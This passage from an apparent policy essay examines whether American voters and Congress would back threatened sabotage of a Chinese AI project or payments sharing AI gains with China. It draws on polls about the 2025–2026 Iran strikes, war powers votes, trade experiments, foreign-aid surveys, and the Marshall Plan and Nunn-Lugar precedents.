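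The measures that Hendrycks and Khoja propose could also make it harder for leaders to back down. China would be less likely to misunderstand a clear list of red lines and responses, but in the experiment about North Korea, voters punished the president only for abandoning an explicit threat. Washington could reduce this problem by giving Beijing the details privately and saying little in public, so that neither government would have made a detailed promise to its own people. A leak would undo much of the benefit, and members of Congress who knew nothing about the arrangement might be furious.

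### Two small surveys about attacking a Chinese project

There is very little direct evidence on whether people would support an attack on a Chinese AI project. In one online study, 42 people from a discussion group whose members tend to know a lot about AI estimated the chances of various kinds of cooperation between the United States and China. About half of them first imagined being the American president during a crisis. In the scenario, a Chinese AI had begun rapidly improving itself, China planned to give it control of the country's military within days or weeks, and the president's advisers unanimously recommended an immediate military strike. Of these participants, 38% authorised the strike.

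That is probably about eight people out of 21. If the 21 had been a random sample of some larger group, support in that group could easily have been anywhere from about 20% to 60%. They were not a random sample of Americans, so we can learn almost nothing about American voters from the result.

A later study used a similar scenario in a survey of about 40 people in the United States. Ninety percent of conservatives and 20% of liberals authorised the strike, though the two groups had similar views on international cooperation over AI. If about half of the participants read the scenario, split evenly between conservatives and liberals, each group had about ten people, and nine conservatives and two liberals authorised the strike. A gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance, but its true size could be anywhere from about 27 to 86 percentage points.

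The scenario also pushed people towards attacking. The nation's survival might be at stake, no better intelligence would arrive in time, and every adviser agreed. Participants could not choose a cyberattack and were not told how China might retaliate. They were also not told whether the president had already made a threat, so their answers can't show whether making one leaves a leader feeling bound to carry it out.

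A proper experiment would give a large, representative sample different versions of the same crisis. The president would make no threat, a vague threat or an explicit one. After China crossed the line, the president would do nothing, order a cyberattack or order a missile strike, and some respondents would then read that China had retaliated. The experiment would also vary the president's party, the certainty of the intelligence, and whether the sabotage was public from the start or came out later. Similar experiments with Chinese citizens and with officials in both countries would help show how the other side might react.

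This would take far more than 40 people. To have a good chance of detecting a ten-point difference in approval between two groups, researchers would need roughly 390 people in each. Testing for the commitment trap is harder, because they would have to measure whether a threat changes the difference in approval between attacking and holding back. Detecting an effect of the same size would take roughly 780 people in each of four groups, or more than 3,000 in total, even if the experiment included only one kind of threat and one kind of attack.

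## American support for strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026

Much larger surveys exist for a real case of preventive force. The United States attacked Iran in June 2025 and again from February 2026, both times partly to stop its nuclear programme. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to this kind of preemption. Pollsters asked thousands of Americans about the attacks, and Congress voted repeatedly on whether to end the second one.

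### From one raid to a long war

On 21 June 2025, American forces bombed three Iranian nuclear facilities in support of an Israeli campaign already under way. Iran attacked an American air base in Qatar two days later, and President Trump announced a ceasefire that night.

The attack that began on 28 February 2026 was far larger. The United States and Israel hit military and nuclear sites across Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired on American bases and allies around the Gulf and closed the Strait of Hormuz, which drove up fuel prices worldwide. The two sides reached a ceasefire in April and signed a memorandum to end the war in June, but Trump resumed airstrikes in July. Reuters' *Iran says contacts over ending war continue* (2026) describes days of talks with Qatari mediators that ended without a breakthrough just before the November elections. ABC News' *Iran live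 updates* (2026) reports that talks were still stalled in early December. The United States was blockading Iran's ports, and the two countries were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than at the start of the war.

The 2025 raid is closer to what MAIM proposes because it was brief and aimed at particular facilities. The 2026 war had wider aims, including a change of government in Iran, but it gives some idea of what voters might face if a rival does not back down after the first attack.

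### Opinion in the first days

Opinion just before a surprise attack is hard to measure. Ipsos' *Poll on Americans views towards U.S. Airstrikes against Iran* (2025) describes a survey of 1,144 adults for the Chicago Council on Global Affairs that began on 20 June, the day before the raid, so some people answered before the bombing and some after.

Polls that started after the raid are easier to interpret, and three of them found more opponents than supporters. Fox News' *Trump angry with Israel, Iran as future of ceasefire remains unclear* (2025) reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll with 36% in support and 45% opposed. In a text-message poll by SSRS for CNN, 44% approved and 56% disapproved. Quinnipiac University's *Voters 51* (2025) found that 42% of registered voters supported the United States joining Israel in strikes on Iran's nuclear sites.

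Reuters/Ipsos and CNN polled again during the first weekend of the 2026 war. Ipsos (2026) asked, "Overall, do you approve or disapprove of U.S. military strikes against Iran?" and 27% approved. In the CNN poll, which Madison365 published, 59% disapproved.

| Poll | Dates | Sample | For | Against | Unsure or no answer | For, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos | 21–23 June 2025 | 1,139 adults | 36% | 45% | 18% | 44% |
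| CNN/SSRS | 22–23 June 2025 | 1,030 adults | 44% | 56% | – | 44% |
| Quinnipiac University | 22–24 June 2025 | Registered voters | 42% | 51% | 7% | 45% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 28 February–1 March 2026 | 1,282 adults | 27% | 43% | 30% | 39% |
| CNN/SSRS | 28 February–1 March 2026 | Adults | 41% | 59% | – | 41% |

The three polls from 2025 agree closely if we exclude people who were unsure. The fall from 36% to 27% in the Reuters/Ipsos polls overstates the loss of support, because more people were undecided but no more were opposed. Americans seem to have been only slightly less willing to support a large war in its first two days than a single raid.

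Presidents often gain public support when a war begins, but that did not happen with the Iran war. The Jerusalem Post's *One in three American back US, Iran war* notes that approval had stayed below 40% since the first strikes, unlike in the opening months of other recent conflicts.

Support came mostly from Republicans. In the June 2025 Quinnipiac poll, Republican voters favoured the strikes by 81% to 15%, while Democrats opposed them by 75% to 15%. Republican support was less intense than Democratic opposition. According to Mediaite's *Most Americans Oppose Trump Airstrikes*, 44% of Republicans in the CNN poll strongly approved, while 60% of Democrats strongly disapproved. In a March 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll that let people say they were unsure, only 55% of Republicans approved and 31% were unsure.

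Many people may have been judging the president more than the policy. An AP-NORC poll from 11–17 June 2026 found that 65% of adults, but only 28% of Republicans, disapproved of how Trump was handling Iran (Fortune, 2026). His overall approval was 37%, so opinion of his handling of Iran was close to opinion of him in general. If a Democratic president sabotaged a Chinese AI project, the parties might swap sides. Or Republicans might oppose the president without Democrats becoming more supportive of force. We cannot tell which is more likely from polls about one president.

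### Whether voters thought the strikes worked

A preventive strike is easier to defend if people believe it worked. The University of Maryland Critical Issues Poll and Ipsos surveyed 1,022 adults on 27–29 June 2025, after the ceasefire had calmed fears of a long war. Even then, just 30% thought the attack had made an Iranian nuclear weapon less likely (*Only 30% of Americans Say U.S. Attack on Iran Made It Less*, 2025). In the CNN poll, 58% thought the strikes would make Iran more of a threat to the United States.

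Sabotaging an AI project could be even harder to present as a success. A president can show photographs of a bombed enrichment plant, but a spoiled training run leaves little visible damage, and the rival can start another one within weeks. The government would also have to reveal what it knew about the project to prove that the delay mattered.

In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of June 2025, 79% of respondents also worried that Iran might target American civilians in retaliation, according to The Star's *Americans worry conflict with Iran could escalate, Reuters/Ipsos poll finds* (2025). Ipsos' *Most Americans support immediately ending U.S. involvement in the conflict with Iran* (2025) reports that Americans opposed military involvement in the Middle East unless the United States was directly threatened. That exception could help supporters of MAIM if they could persuade voters that a rival's superintelligence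 is a direct threat.

### Stopping a weapon or fighting a war

Far more Americans supported airstrikes on Iran than supported sending ground troops. In June 2025, 44% approved of the airstrikes, but only 9% favoured sending ground troops and 68% were opposed. CNN (2025) reported that even supporters of the airstrikes opposed ground troops by more than two to one.

Support also depended on the aim. In March 2026, 48% of respondents told Ipsos they would be more likely to support continued military action if it ended Iran's nuclear programme, including 73% of Republicans, 42% of independents and 32% of Democrats. This is the most encouraging result for supporters of preventive force, since far more people said this than approved of the strikes. But respondents were asked to imagine success, and being "more likely to support" action does not mean they would support it. Nearly as many, 47%, said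 the same about a change to a friendly government, so ending the nuclear programme had little more appeal than another good outcome.

In the same survey, 45% of respondents, including 34% of Republicans, said they would be less likely to support the campaign if fuel prices rose, according to The Jerusalem Post.

Prices rose, and in a Chicago Council/Ipsos poll of 1,018 adults on 1–3 May, 86% thought the war had been bad for the American cost of living and 65% thought it had been bad for national security. *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs* (Montanaro, 2026) reports that 63% of Republicans said the war had been good for national security, compared with 8% of Democrats. By late June, one in four Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that the war had been worth its costs. In a Washington Post-Ipsos poll in July, nearly 70% thought it was not "worth fighting".

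These polls asked different questions, so together they don't show a steady decline in support. About one in three Americans still supported the war in a Reuters/Ipsos poll in late July, slightly more than had approved of the strikes in March. The war seems to have started with a small group of loyal supporters and kept most of them. In late September, Americans still disagreed about how to end it, according to YouGov's *Deal or annihilation?* (2026), although most disapproved of how Trump was handling it.

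The war also weakens the argument that threats are cheap, because a threat that a president has to carry out can cost as much as a large programme of payments. Trump told PBS that the spending was "very cheap" because Iran would never have a nuclear weapon. By November the Defense Department put the cost at $48.3 billion, nearly as much as Congress provides for diplomacy and foreign aid in a year.

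### What Congress could stop

Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president has 60 days to end military action or get approval from Congress. Opponents of the war began forcing votes on it within days. At first, nearly all members voted with their party. JURIST's *US Senate rejects war powers resolution on Iran* (2026) records that Rand Paul was the only Republican senator to vote for limits on 4 March, and John Fetterman the only Democrat to vote against them.

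The table gives the main votes of 2026, with votes to limit the war first.

| Date | Chamber | For–against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Senate | 47–53 | Failed |
| 5 March | House | 212–219 | Failed |
| 15 April | Senate | 47–52 | Failed |
| 30 April | Senate | 47–50 | Failed |
| 13 May | Senate | 49–50 | Failed |
| 3 June | House | 215–208 | Passed |
| 16 June | Senate | 47–48 | Failed |
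| 23 June | Senate | 50–48 | Passed |
| 23 July | House | 214–208 | Passed |
| 23 July | Senate | 47–49 | Failed |

The Senate again rejected a war powers bid on 30 April, when the conflict reached the 60-day limit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Rejects War Powers Bid as Iran Conflict Hits 60 Days* (2026). Trump then declared that the ceasefire had "terminated" hostilities, The Algemeiner's *US Senate Blocks Latest Bid to Rein in Trump Iran War Powers* (2026) reported, although American ships were still blockading Iranian ports.

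Republican unity weakened slightly as the war went on. The Senate first voted to advance a measure limiting Trump's war powers on 19 May, when Bill Cassidy became the fourth Republican to support one. Majumdar (2026), in *US Senate advances measure to limit Trump's Iran war powers*, notes that Cassidy had just lost his primary to an opponent backed by Trump, so he had less to fear from voting against the president. In the House, Republican leaders sent members home early in May when a resolution looked likely to pass, but the House passed it when they returned, according to Michigan Public's *House passes war powers resolution directing Trump to end hostilities with Iran* (2026).

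The Senate approved the House's measure on 23 June. Both chambers had voted in 2019 to end American involvement in the Saudi-led war in Yemen, but Trump vetoed that measure and the Senate failed to override him, according to Common Dreams. Trump could not veto the 2026 resolution because it was of a kind that does not go to the president for signature, as Zengerle explains in *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (2026). Two Republicans were absent, and if both had voted against the resolution, it would have failed on a tie. The four Republicans who voted for it had also backed a similar measure that failed a week earlier, as CBS News' *Senate rejects latest resolution to limit Trump's Iran war powers* reported.

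The resolution did not stop the war. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1983 that such measures have legal effect only if they go to the president for signature or veto. The White House also argued that the 1973 law was unconstitutional and that hostilities had already ended. Trump resumed the airstrikes within weeks.

On 23 July the House passed another resolution, but the Senate blocked a similar one. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *House votes to limit Trump on Iran* (2026) reports that the leading House Democrat on foreign affairs planned to seek a lawsuit, while Senator Tim Kaine was turning to the budget. Congress was then considering $73 billion, largely to pay for the war. A refusal of money is harder for a president to ignore than a resolution, and Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. But a president could finish a cyberattack or a single missile strike on a data centre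 long before Congress debated the funding or the War Powers Resolution's 60-day deadline arrived.

Chinese leaders therefore could not safely dismiss an American threat just because polls showed opposition to it. The war with Iran suggests that a president can start an attack with 27% approval and continue it despite votes in both chambers, as long as most of his own party stays loyal. Voters may punish the president afterwards, but their opposition did not prevent the attack. Republicans lost both chambers in November 2026, though the effect of the war is hard to separate from Trump's general unpopularity and other causes of high prices.

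### Retaliation against data centres

Iran's response reached the AI industry within weeks, when Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and another in Bahrain in March 2026. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026) calls this the first deliberate physical attack on private data centres in military history. Iran's Revolutionary Guard then published a list of targets that included dozens of sites run by Microsoft, Google and other American companies.

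The companies had not carried out the strikes on Iran, but they owned valuable, visible buildings that Iran could reach. Balents argues that companies can no longer treat data centres that do significant military work as neutral commercial property, and that running military and commercial jobs in the same building puts both at risk. A company that sells computing to the Pentagon could therefore expose its hospital and bank customers to the effects of an attack.

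MAIM would make this problem worse for American companies. Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage is feasible partly because the largest data centres, including American ones, produce too much heat to put underground easily. Balents points to Northern Virginia, where more than 300 data centres stand close to the Pentagon and the CIA. Their owners would have a strong reason to lobby against a threat that invited attacks on the data centres, or to ask the government to pay for missile defences and insurance. Residents who already dislike living near a data centre would have a new reason to object.

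### How a Chinese AI project would differ

Iran could hit bases, ships and neighbouring countries but, unlike China, could not strike American cities with missiles. By late July the war had killed 18 American service members and injured nearly 430. A war with China could kill far more people in a day. Since 79% of Americans worried about attacks on civilians even when the enemy was Iran, open strikes on China would probably frighten many more voters, including some who supported the 2025 raid.

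Americans had also heard for more than twenty years that Iran might build a nuclear bomb. Iran denied wanting one and said it was enriching uranium for power plants, but voters knew what a nuclear weapon could do. A president who wanted to stop fully autonomous AI research would first have to explain what that research is and why it is dangerous. Most Americans also see China as more of an economic threat than a military one. In a March 2026 survey of 1,025 adults that Montanaro describes, 56% held this view and 29% held the opposite.

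A large AI project would also be mostly civilian. Private companies would probably run it, and the same buildings might serve hospitals, banks and schools. A strike could kill engineers and cut off services to millions of people, and pictures of the damage would look very different from those of a bombed enrichment plant. China could argue that the project was meant to cure diseases, and some American scientists might agree.

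These differences suggest that an open attack on a Chinese project would be less popular than the strikes on Iran, though hidden sabotage might not be. Before the bombing, the United States and Israel had used cyberattacks to disrupt Iran's nuclear facilities, and the first steps of MAIM resemble that campaign more than an air raid. Polls about bombing are weak evidence of whether voters would object to a computer fault abroad that killed nobody and that their government never admitted causing.

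## Whether voters accept gains for a rival

Polls about Iran show how Americans feel about using force, but support for sharing AI gains depends more on how they feel about a rival getting richer. In trade experiments, most Americans accept a partner's gains as long as Americans gain too, but they like a deal less if China gains more than they do. These results only partly support opponents of payments to China, who expect voters to treat its gains as their own losses.

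### Experiments on who gains from trade

*The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences* (Mutz and Kim, 2017) describes a December 2013 survey in which 2,350 Americans rated a trade policy on a four-point scale. Some read that the policy would create jobs in the United States and destroy them in the partner country. Others read the reverse, and the rest read that both countries would gain jobs.

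As long as Americans gained jobs, support was almost the same whether the partner gained or lost, with average ratings of 2.78 and 2.74. Support fell sharply when Americans lost jobs. In the most lopsided version, where one American lost a job and 1,000 people abroad gained jobs, only 22% were in favour.

Much would therefore depend on whether voters thought sharing AI made Americans worse off. Selling Chinese hospitals monitored access to an American model looks like a gain for both countries. A payment from the US Treasury looks like a loss for Americans, unless voters believe it has bought them some safety.

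The averages also combine groups that reacted differently. People who prefer hierarchy between groups to equality, a preference psychologists call *social dominance orientation*, liked the policy more when the partner lost jobs. So did the half of respondents who had said in an earlier survey that trade helps employment in one country and hurts it in the other. Both groups leaned Republican. When both countries gained, Democrats supported the policy more than Republicans did.

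Respondents also thought that Americans gained less when the partner gained too, even though the American gain was the same. A president who advertised how much China would benefit from a deal might therefore make Americans think they would gain less from it.

Someone might want to do better than a foreign country but also dislike putting its people out of work, and in Mutz and Kim's comparison the two feelings could cancel out. In *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*, Yeung and Quek (2022) separated them in a survey of 1,733 Americans in August 2018, during President Trump's first trade war with China.

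Some respondents read about removing import limits, which would benefit citizens of both countries. Others read about imposing limits, which would help Americans and hurt the foreigners. About half of each group also read that the effect on the foreigners would be larger than on Americans. The table shows average support on a scale from 0 to 6.

| Policy | Partner | Without the extra information | When the foreigners gain or lose more |
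|---|---|---|---|
| Remove import limits (both gain) | China | 4.40 | 3.69 |
| Remove import limits (both gain) | Unnamed country | 4.89 | 4.59 |
| Impose import limits (foreigners lose) | China | 3.39 | 2.82 |
| Impose import limits (foreigners lose) | Unnamed country | 3.38 | 2.58 |

Learning that China would gain more lowered support by 0.71 points. The drop for an unnamed country was less than half as large and could have been due to chance. So Americans care about relative gains, particularly China's. But average support for the deal with China stayed above the midpoint of the scale even when China gained more.

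In the bottom half of the table, Americans liked import limits less when the limits hurt Chinese citizens more, and many explained that they did not want to make other people suffer. If they had mainly wanted to get ahead of China, they should have liked the more harmful limits better. Sabotage that cut off AI services to Chinese hospitals might provoke the same reaction, although voters who felt threatened by China would probably accept more harm than they would from a tariff.

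Fairness may explain part of the reaction to China's larger gains. In *Fair Share?*, Brutger and Rathbun (2021) found evidence that Americans object more to an unequal trade deal when their own country does worse than the other, a pattern they call "asymmetric fairness".

The evidence is less clear on how much the partner's hostility matters. Yeung and Quek describe an experiment from 2001 in which Americans most wanted to restrict trade when the United States was losing ground to a country that was both rich and an enemy. In another, from 2002, people were more willing to accept a deal that brought small gains to the United States and major gains to its partner when the partner was Russia or Canada than when it was China or Japan. Japan was an American ally, so respondents seem to have worried about economic competition as well as hostility, and China now raises both worries.

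These experiments concerned ordinary trade, and voters might react much more strongly to Chinese gains in AI if they thought those gains would strengthen the Chinese military. Yeung and Quek's sample also did not represent the whole country, because they recruited people through an online marketplace for small tasks.

### What Americans think of foreign aid

Payments to China would also look like foreign aid, whose cost Americans overestimate. In *Budgetary Illusions* (2026), Goldberg and Woodworth collected surveys spanning more than thirty years and found that Americans typically think aid takes 20% to 25% of the federal budget, when the true share is about 1% or less. When pollsters asked how much the government should spend, the typical answer was about 10%.

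Many Americans change their minds about foreign aid when they learn how little of the budget it takes up. KFF, a health policy research organisation, polled Americans in February 2025, while the Trump administration was closing the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which managed much of the country's aid. According to KFF's *Two Thirds Believe Dissolving USAID Will Lead to More Illness and Death* (2025), 58% said the country had been spending too much on aid, but the share fell to 34% after they learned that aid was about 1% of the budget.

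The correction works less well on Republicans than it used to. Goldberg and Woodworth looked at people who had first said the United States spent too much. In 2000, Republicans and Democrats in this group were about equally likely to keep that view after hearing the true figure. By 2025, 62% of the Republicans kept it, compared with 34% of the Democrats.

Poll results since the cuts depend on the question asked. In June 2025, 79% of Republicans and 53% of independents said the government spent too much on other countries, according to AP-NORC's *Few want spending reductions on federal benefit programs* (2025). A year later, the Rockefeller Foundation's *An American Perspective on Foreign Aid* (2026) reported that 54% of 2,022 voters had a favourable view of aid and 35% an unfavourable one. When told that aid had been 1% of the budget, 78% called that about right or too low.

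The Rockefeller Foundation supports foreign aid. Its survey went on to present voters with a series of arguments for aid, after which 70% were favourable, but in a real campaign voters would also hear arguments against it. People can also like aid in general and still want the United States to do less. KFF's *Public Views on Foreign Aid and Global Health Spending* (2026) found that in April 2026 only 45% wanted the country to play a leading or major role in improving health in developing countries, the lowest figure since KFF first asked in 2016.

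Supporters of payments to China could try the same correction. A payment of 1% of American GDP, about $320 billion a year, would equal less than 5% of federal spending in 2024, far below the share most people think already goes to aid. But it would be more than four times what the country spent on aid before the cuts.

The cost per taxpayer would also sound worse. Voice of the People's *US Spending on Foreign Aid* (2025) describes a survey that put the cost of aid at about $60 a year for the median taxpayer, and 84% of respondents thought it appropriate to spend at least 1% of the budget on aid. By the same calculation, a $320 billion payment would cost that taxpayer about $270 a year, and all of it would go to China.

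Some voters also support aid because it works against China. In the Rockefeller survey, 67% supported aid programmes to counter Chinese and Russian influence. This was the least popular of the eight types of aid, but Republicans liked it more than Democrats did. Republicans also found the argument that aid keeps Americans safe more convincing than any other general argument for aid. A president could use that argument to defend payments to China, but would have to persuade voters who want aid to weaken China that strengthening it would make them safer.

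### Polls on China and AI

Several organisations polled Americans about China and technology in the spring and summer of 2026, and some of them campaign on the subject. American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank that wants to ban all sales of advanced AI chips to China, commissioned a survey from YouGov. Morning Consult carried out the *National Tracking Poll* (2026) for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that lobbies for AI regulation.

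In *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations* (2026), the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a foreign policy research group, reports two surveys it ran with the broadcaster NPR and the pollster Ipsos. *Export Control Toplines* (2026) is by the AI Policy Institute, a non-profit that polls Americans about AI policy.

| Poll | Who answered | What they supported | For | Other answers |
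|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Council on Global Affairs, March and May | About 1,000 adults in each survey | Banning American companies from selling sensitive high-tech products to China | 69% | – |
| Chicago Council on Global Affairs, March and May | About 1,000 adults in each survey | Lower tariffs on China if it buys more American farm goods | 72% | – |
| American Compass, May | 1,000 adults | Banning all sales of AI chips to China | 58% | 33% would sell only older chips, 9% the most advanced |
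| American Compass, May | 1,000 adults | A deal with China for more economic cooperation | 66% | 12% wanted a hard line, 22% were unsure |
| ARI, May | 750 Republican voters | Trump negotiating an AI agreement with China | 77% | 9% opposed, 14% were unsure |
| AI Policy Institute, June | 1,023 likely voters | Putting security from "America's enemies" above faster AI innovation | 67% | 21% put innovation first |

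The wording of a poll question affects how much we can learn from the result. American Compass gave people arguments for and against selling AI chips to China and asked them to choose. It then added a compromise, selling chips "a year or two behind the most advanced ones", again with arguments on both sides. Even with this option, 58% chose "We should prohibit the sale of any AI chips to China," including half of Democrats and two-thirds of Republicans.

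That leaves 42% who would sell China at least older chips. Monitored access to a model might be more popular than chip sales, but 70% of respondents in the same survey agreed that the Chinese Communist Party controls both private companies and the military, and that helping one can therefore help the other. Many of them would probably doubt that a model meant for Chinese hospitals would be used only in hospitals.

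The AI Policy Institute's questions are easier to agree with. In one, 64 percent chose "Restricting sales when needed to protect U.S. national security" over helping American companies sell more technology. Someone could give that answer and still think restricting a medical model was unnecessary. The Chicago Council's question has a similar problem, because calling a product "sensitive" already suggests a reason not to sell it.

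ARI's question, by contrast, was worded in a way that encouraged support. ARI told Republican voters that Trump could "force them to agree to American rules" on AI. ARI said the rules would stop terrorists from using AI to launch cyberattacks or build biological weapons, keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons, and ensure that "America, not China, sets the global standard". Forty-seven percent strongly supported negotiating such an agreement, and another 30% somewhat supported it.

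There is good evidence that Americans dislike transfers of technology, but ARI's question is weak evidence that they like agreements to limit AI. China receives nothing in the agreement in the question, and the United States does not clearly give up anything. The result suggests that most Republican voters don't object to Trump negotiating with China over AI, but not that they would accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres.

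The polls fit a slightly different pattern, in which Americans tend to support a deal with China when they can see what they will get from it, such as farm sales or safer AI, but oppose giving China technology that it might use against them. The trade experiments fit this pattern too. American Compass asked people who opposed at least some chip sales which argument they found most convincing. The most common choice was the danger of AI, especially in the hands of an authoritarian government, not the need for the United States to build the biggest possible lead. Many opponents might therefore accept a transfer if they could be convinced that it was harmless.

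### Whether Americans insist on staying ahead

An agreement to limit AI on both sides would also require the United States to slow down. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by Change Research. A majority preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China as a result. Swartz does not give the percentage, so the majority could be small.

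This is the most encouraging of these results for supporters of mutual restraint. But respondents were weighing their own safety against the American lead, and some who would slow American companies to protect American children might refuse to do so at China's request. In an earlier Change Research survey, from March 2025, most voters also supported maintaining that lead and slowing China's AI development.

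It is hard to say how much Americans value leading the world in AI. In June 2026, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead, while 22% said it was not too important or not at all important, according to the Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) appears to show stronger support, with 72% rating its importance at six or higher out of ten. The surveys used different scales, so they don't show that enthusiasm fell between 2025 and 2026.

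Pew also found that 36% of Americans thought China was ahead in AI, while 12% thought the United States was. This makes it harder to persuade voters with the usual argument for sharing, that the leader should reassure a rival that is falling behind. A voter who thinks China is winning would see little reason to reassure it, and might see sharing the gains as paying tribute.

Attitudes can change within a few years. The Chicago Council found that Americans' support for broad cuts in trade with China fell from 57% in 2021 to 34% in 2026. Support for higher tariffs fell from 55% to 38% in less than two years. But support for banning sales of sensitive technology was about the same in 2026 as in 2025. Americans seem to be more relaxed about buying Chinese goods than they were, but no more willing to sell China sensitive technology.

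Younger people are less worried about chip sales and about American leadership in AI. In the American Compass survey, 39% of the youngest adults wanted to ban all chip sales, compared with 69% of those born between 1946 and 1964. Only 122 people were in the youngest group, so its true figure could easily be nine points higher or lower. In Pew's larger survey, 26% of adults under 30 thought American leadership in AI was extremely or very important, compared with 56% of those aged 65 or over. Sharing could become easier to defend over time if young people keep these views, but they may grow more suspicious of China as they age or after a crisis.

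### A poll about sharing AI wealth

None of these polls asked whether the United States should give China part of the wealth from AI. The results would probably depend a great deal on how the question described the deal. Consider two ways of asking about it:

- Should the United States send China $320 billion a year from the profits of American AI?
- Should the United States let Chinese hospitals buy access to American AI, which American engineers could switch off, if China stops its most dangerous AI projects and inspectors confirm it?

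Both describe benefit-sharing. Most Americans would probably reject the first because it sounds like a loss for them. The second resembles the trade of lower tariffs for farm purchases that 72% supported, but the widespread belief that Chinese companies and the Chinese military are inseparable would weaken support for it. Support might fall between the 72% who liked the farm deal and the 42% who would sell China some AI chips, though this is only a guess.

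A useful survey would randomly vary the form of the benefit and what China gave in return. It would also include a version of the deal with a friendly country, to show how much of the opposition was to China and how much to sharing with anyone. Some respondents should read an opponent's best argument before answering, since opponents would make that argument against any president who proposed such a deal.

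### Paying citizens first

The argument that a government owes its own citizens a share of AI gains first would be especially hard to answer. Suppose AI has made American companies very rich but put many people out of work, and an unemployed truck driver in Ohio hears that the government is sending some of the money to China. The driver could reasonably make this argument without resenting China's gains at all.

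Many people already think this way about trade. Mutz and Kim asked respondents to explain their answers, and in cases where Americans lost jobs and foreigners gained them, more than half of the comments favoured Americans or disparaged foreigners. "We need to take care of our own first, neighbors second," one person wrote. Another thought Americans should consider policies to benefit other countries only after unemployment lines, homelessness and child hunger were gone at home. Some of these respondents expressed sympathy for the foreigners, so a campaign against prejudice might not change their minds.

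Describing AI as a race may strengthen this preference. *How Much is One American Worth?* (2020) argues that people everywhere value their compatriots' livelihoods above foreigners', and that the gap widens when they see trade as a competition. About half of the respondents in the American Compass survey thought winning the AI race was at least somewhat important. A quarter said AI is not a race because everyone benefits from technological progress.

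Many Americans also doubt that AI will make their own lives better. Swartz reports that 70% of voters in a February 2026 survey expected AI to make their lives somewhat or very different within five years, and that more of them expected the change to be negative (43%) than positive (25%). In the Pew survey, 51% thought AI would widen the gap between rich and poor countries, and 7% thought AI would narrow it. Neither question covered how the gains would be divided within the United States, but a president who proposed sharing them with China would be speaking to many people who did not expect to gain anything themselves.

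Supporters could reply that payments to China are security spending, and that the government buys submarines without waiting for every citizen to be prosperous. But the driver in Ohio would have to take the government's word that the payments made war less likely.

The government could also pay citizens first, for example by promising Americans ten dollars from AI for every dollar that went to China. If China received $320 billion a year, Americans would receive $3.2 trillion, or about $9,400 each. The $3.2 trillion is a tenth of the current US economy, so the plan would work only after AI had made the country much richer. An opponent could still point out that Americans would get another $940 each if China got nothing, but would then be attacking a programme that also paid every voter.

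Another option is to tax sales of AI services to China and send the proceeds to citizens, but the payments would probably be small. If American companies sold $50 billion of AI services to China each year and the government took a fifth, each American would receive about $30. Few voters would defend the deal for that amount, so it would still need political support from the companies and workers who earned the other $40 billion.

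## How Congress has treated aid and technology sales to adversaries

American presidents have several times offered money, fuel or technology to hostile governments, and Congress has had to decide whether to fund these offers, restrict them or let them proceed. Those decisions are better evidence than polls about hypothetical deals, although none of the older cases involved a rival with an economy like China's. The closest current case is the sale of AI chips to China, which President Trump has allowed and Congress was preparing to restrict in early December 2026.

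### The Marshall Plan

In June 1947 Secretary of State George Marshall offered American money to rebuild Europe and said the policy was not directed against any country. The Soviet Union could formally take part. American planners expected Stalin to refuse, because members would have to share economic records and plan their recovery together. He did, and he forced Czechoslovakia, which had already accepted, to pull out.

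Stalin's refusal to join the Marshall Plan made it much easier to pass. If he had accepted, Congress might well have refused to pay for it. Republicans controlled both chambers, and the Truman administration wanted $17 billion over about four years. Opponents called the plan "Operation Rathole", and Senator Robert Taft tried to cut the first year's money. In February 1948, communists seized power in Czechoslovakia. The following month the Senate approved the plan by 69 votes to 17 and the House by 329 to 74.

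Congress also told the plan's administrator to withhold goods that countries would use to make products for Eastern Europe, if the United States would not have licensed its own exports of those products there. American industry benefited too, because much of the money bought American goods and at least half of the cargo from American ports had to travel on American ships where these were available.

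The Marshall Plan cost about $13 billion before it ended in December 1951, when Congress was moving foreign aid towards military purposes because of the Korean War. That was a little over 1% of American GDP a year, about the same share as the $320 billion payment to China considered earlier. Congress was willing to spend that much to strengthen other countries against a rival. Some of those countries, including Italy and western Germany, had been at war with the United States a few years before, so the plan is a precedent for helping former enemies but not a current rival.

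### Paying to dismantle Soviet weapons

The Nunn-Lugar programme comes closer to paying a rival. In 1991 the Soviet Union was falling apart with roughly 30,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. Representative Les Aspin and Senator Sam Nunn, the Democrats who chaired the two armed services committees, proposed taking $1 billion from the defence budget for food, medicine and help with the weapons. They dropped the idea in November because members did not want to vote for aid to Moscow. Both parties had just seen a Democrat win a Senate race in Pennsylvania by campaigning on problems at home.

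Nunn and the Republican senator Richard Lugar then proposed a narrower bill that let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million on destroying and securing Soviet weapons. The Senate passed it by 86 to 8 later the same month. The recipient was the same, but the sum was smaller and the bill had a prominent Republican sponsor, which must have helped. Its supporters had also stopped describing the money as aid, and senators could now tell voters that it would destroy missiles aimed at them.

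The Nunn-Lugar programme cost the Pentagon around $8 billion over two decades. It deactivated more than 7,500 strategic warheads and helped remove all nuclear weapons from Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. Lugar regularly published a scorecard of the missiles, submarines and warheads the programme had eliminated. American contractors did much of the work, which irritated Russian officials but gave US companies a reason to defend the budget.

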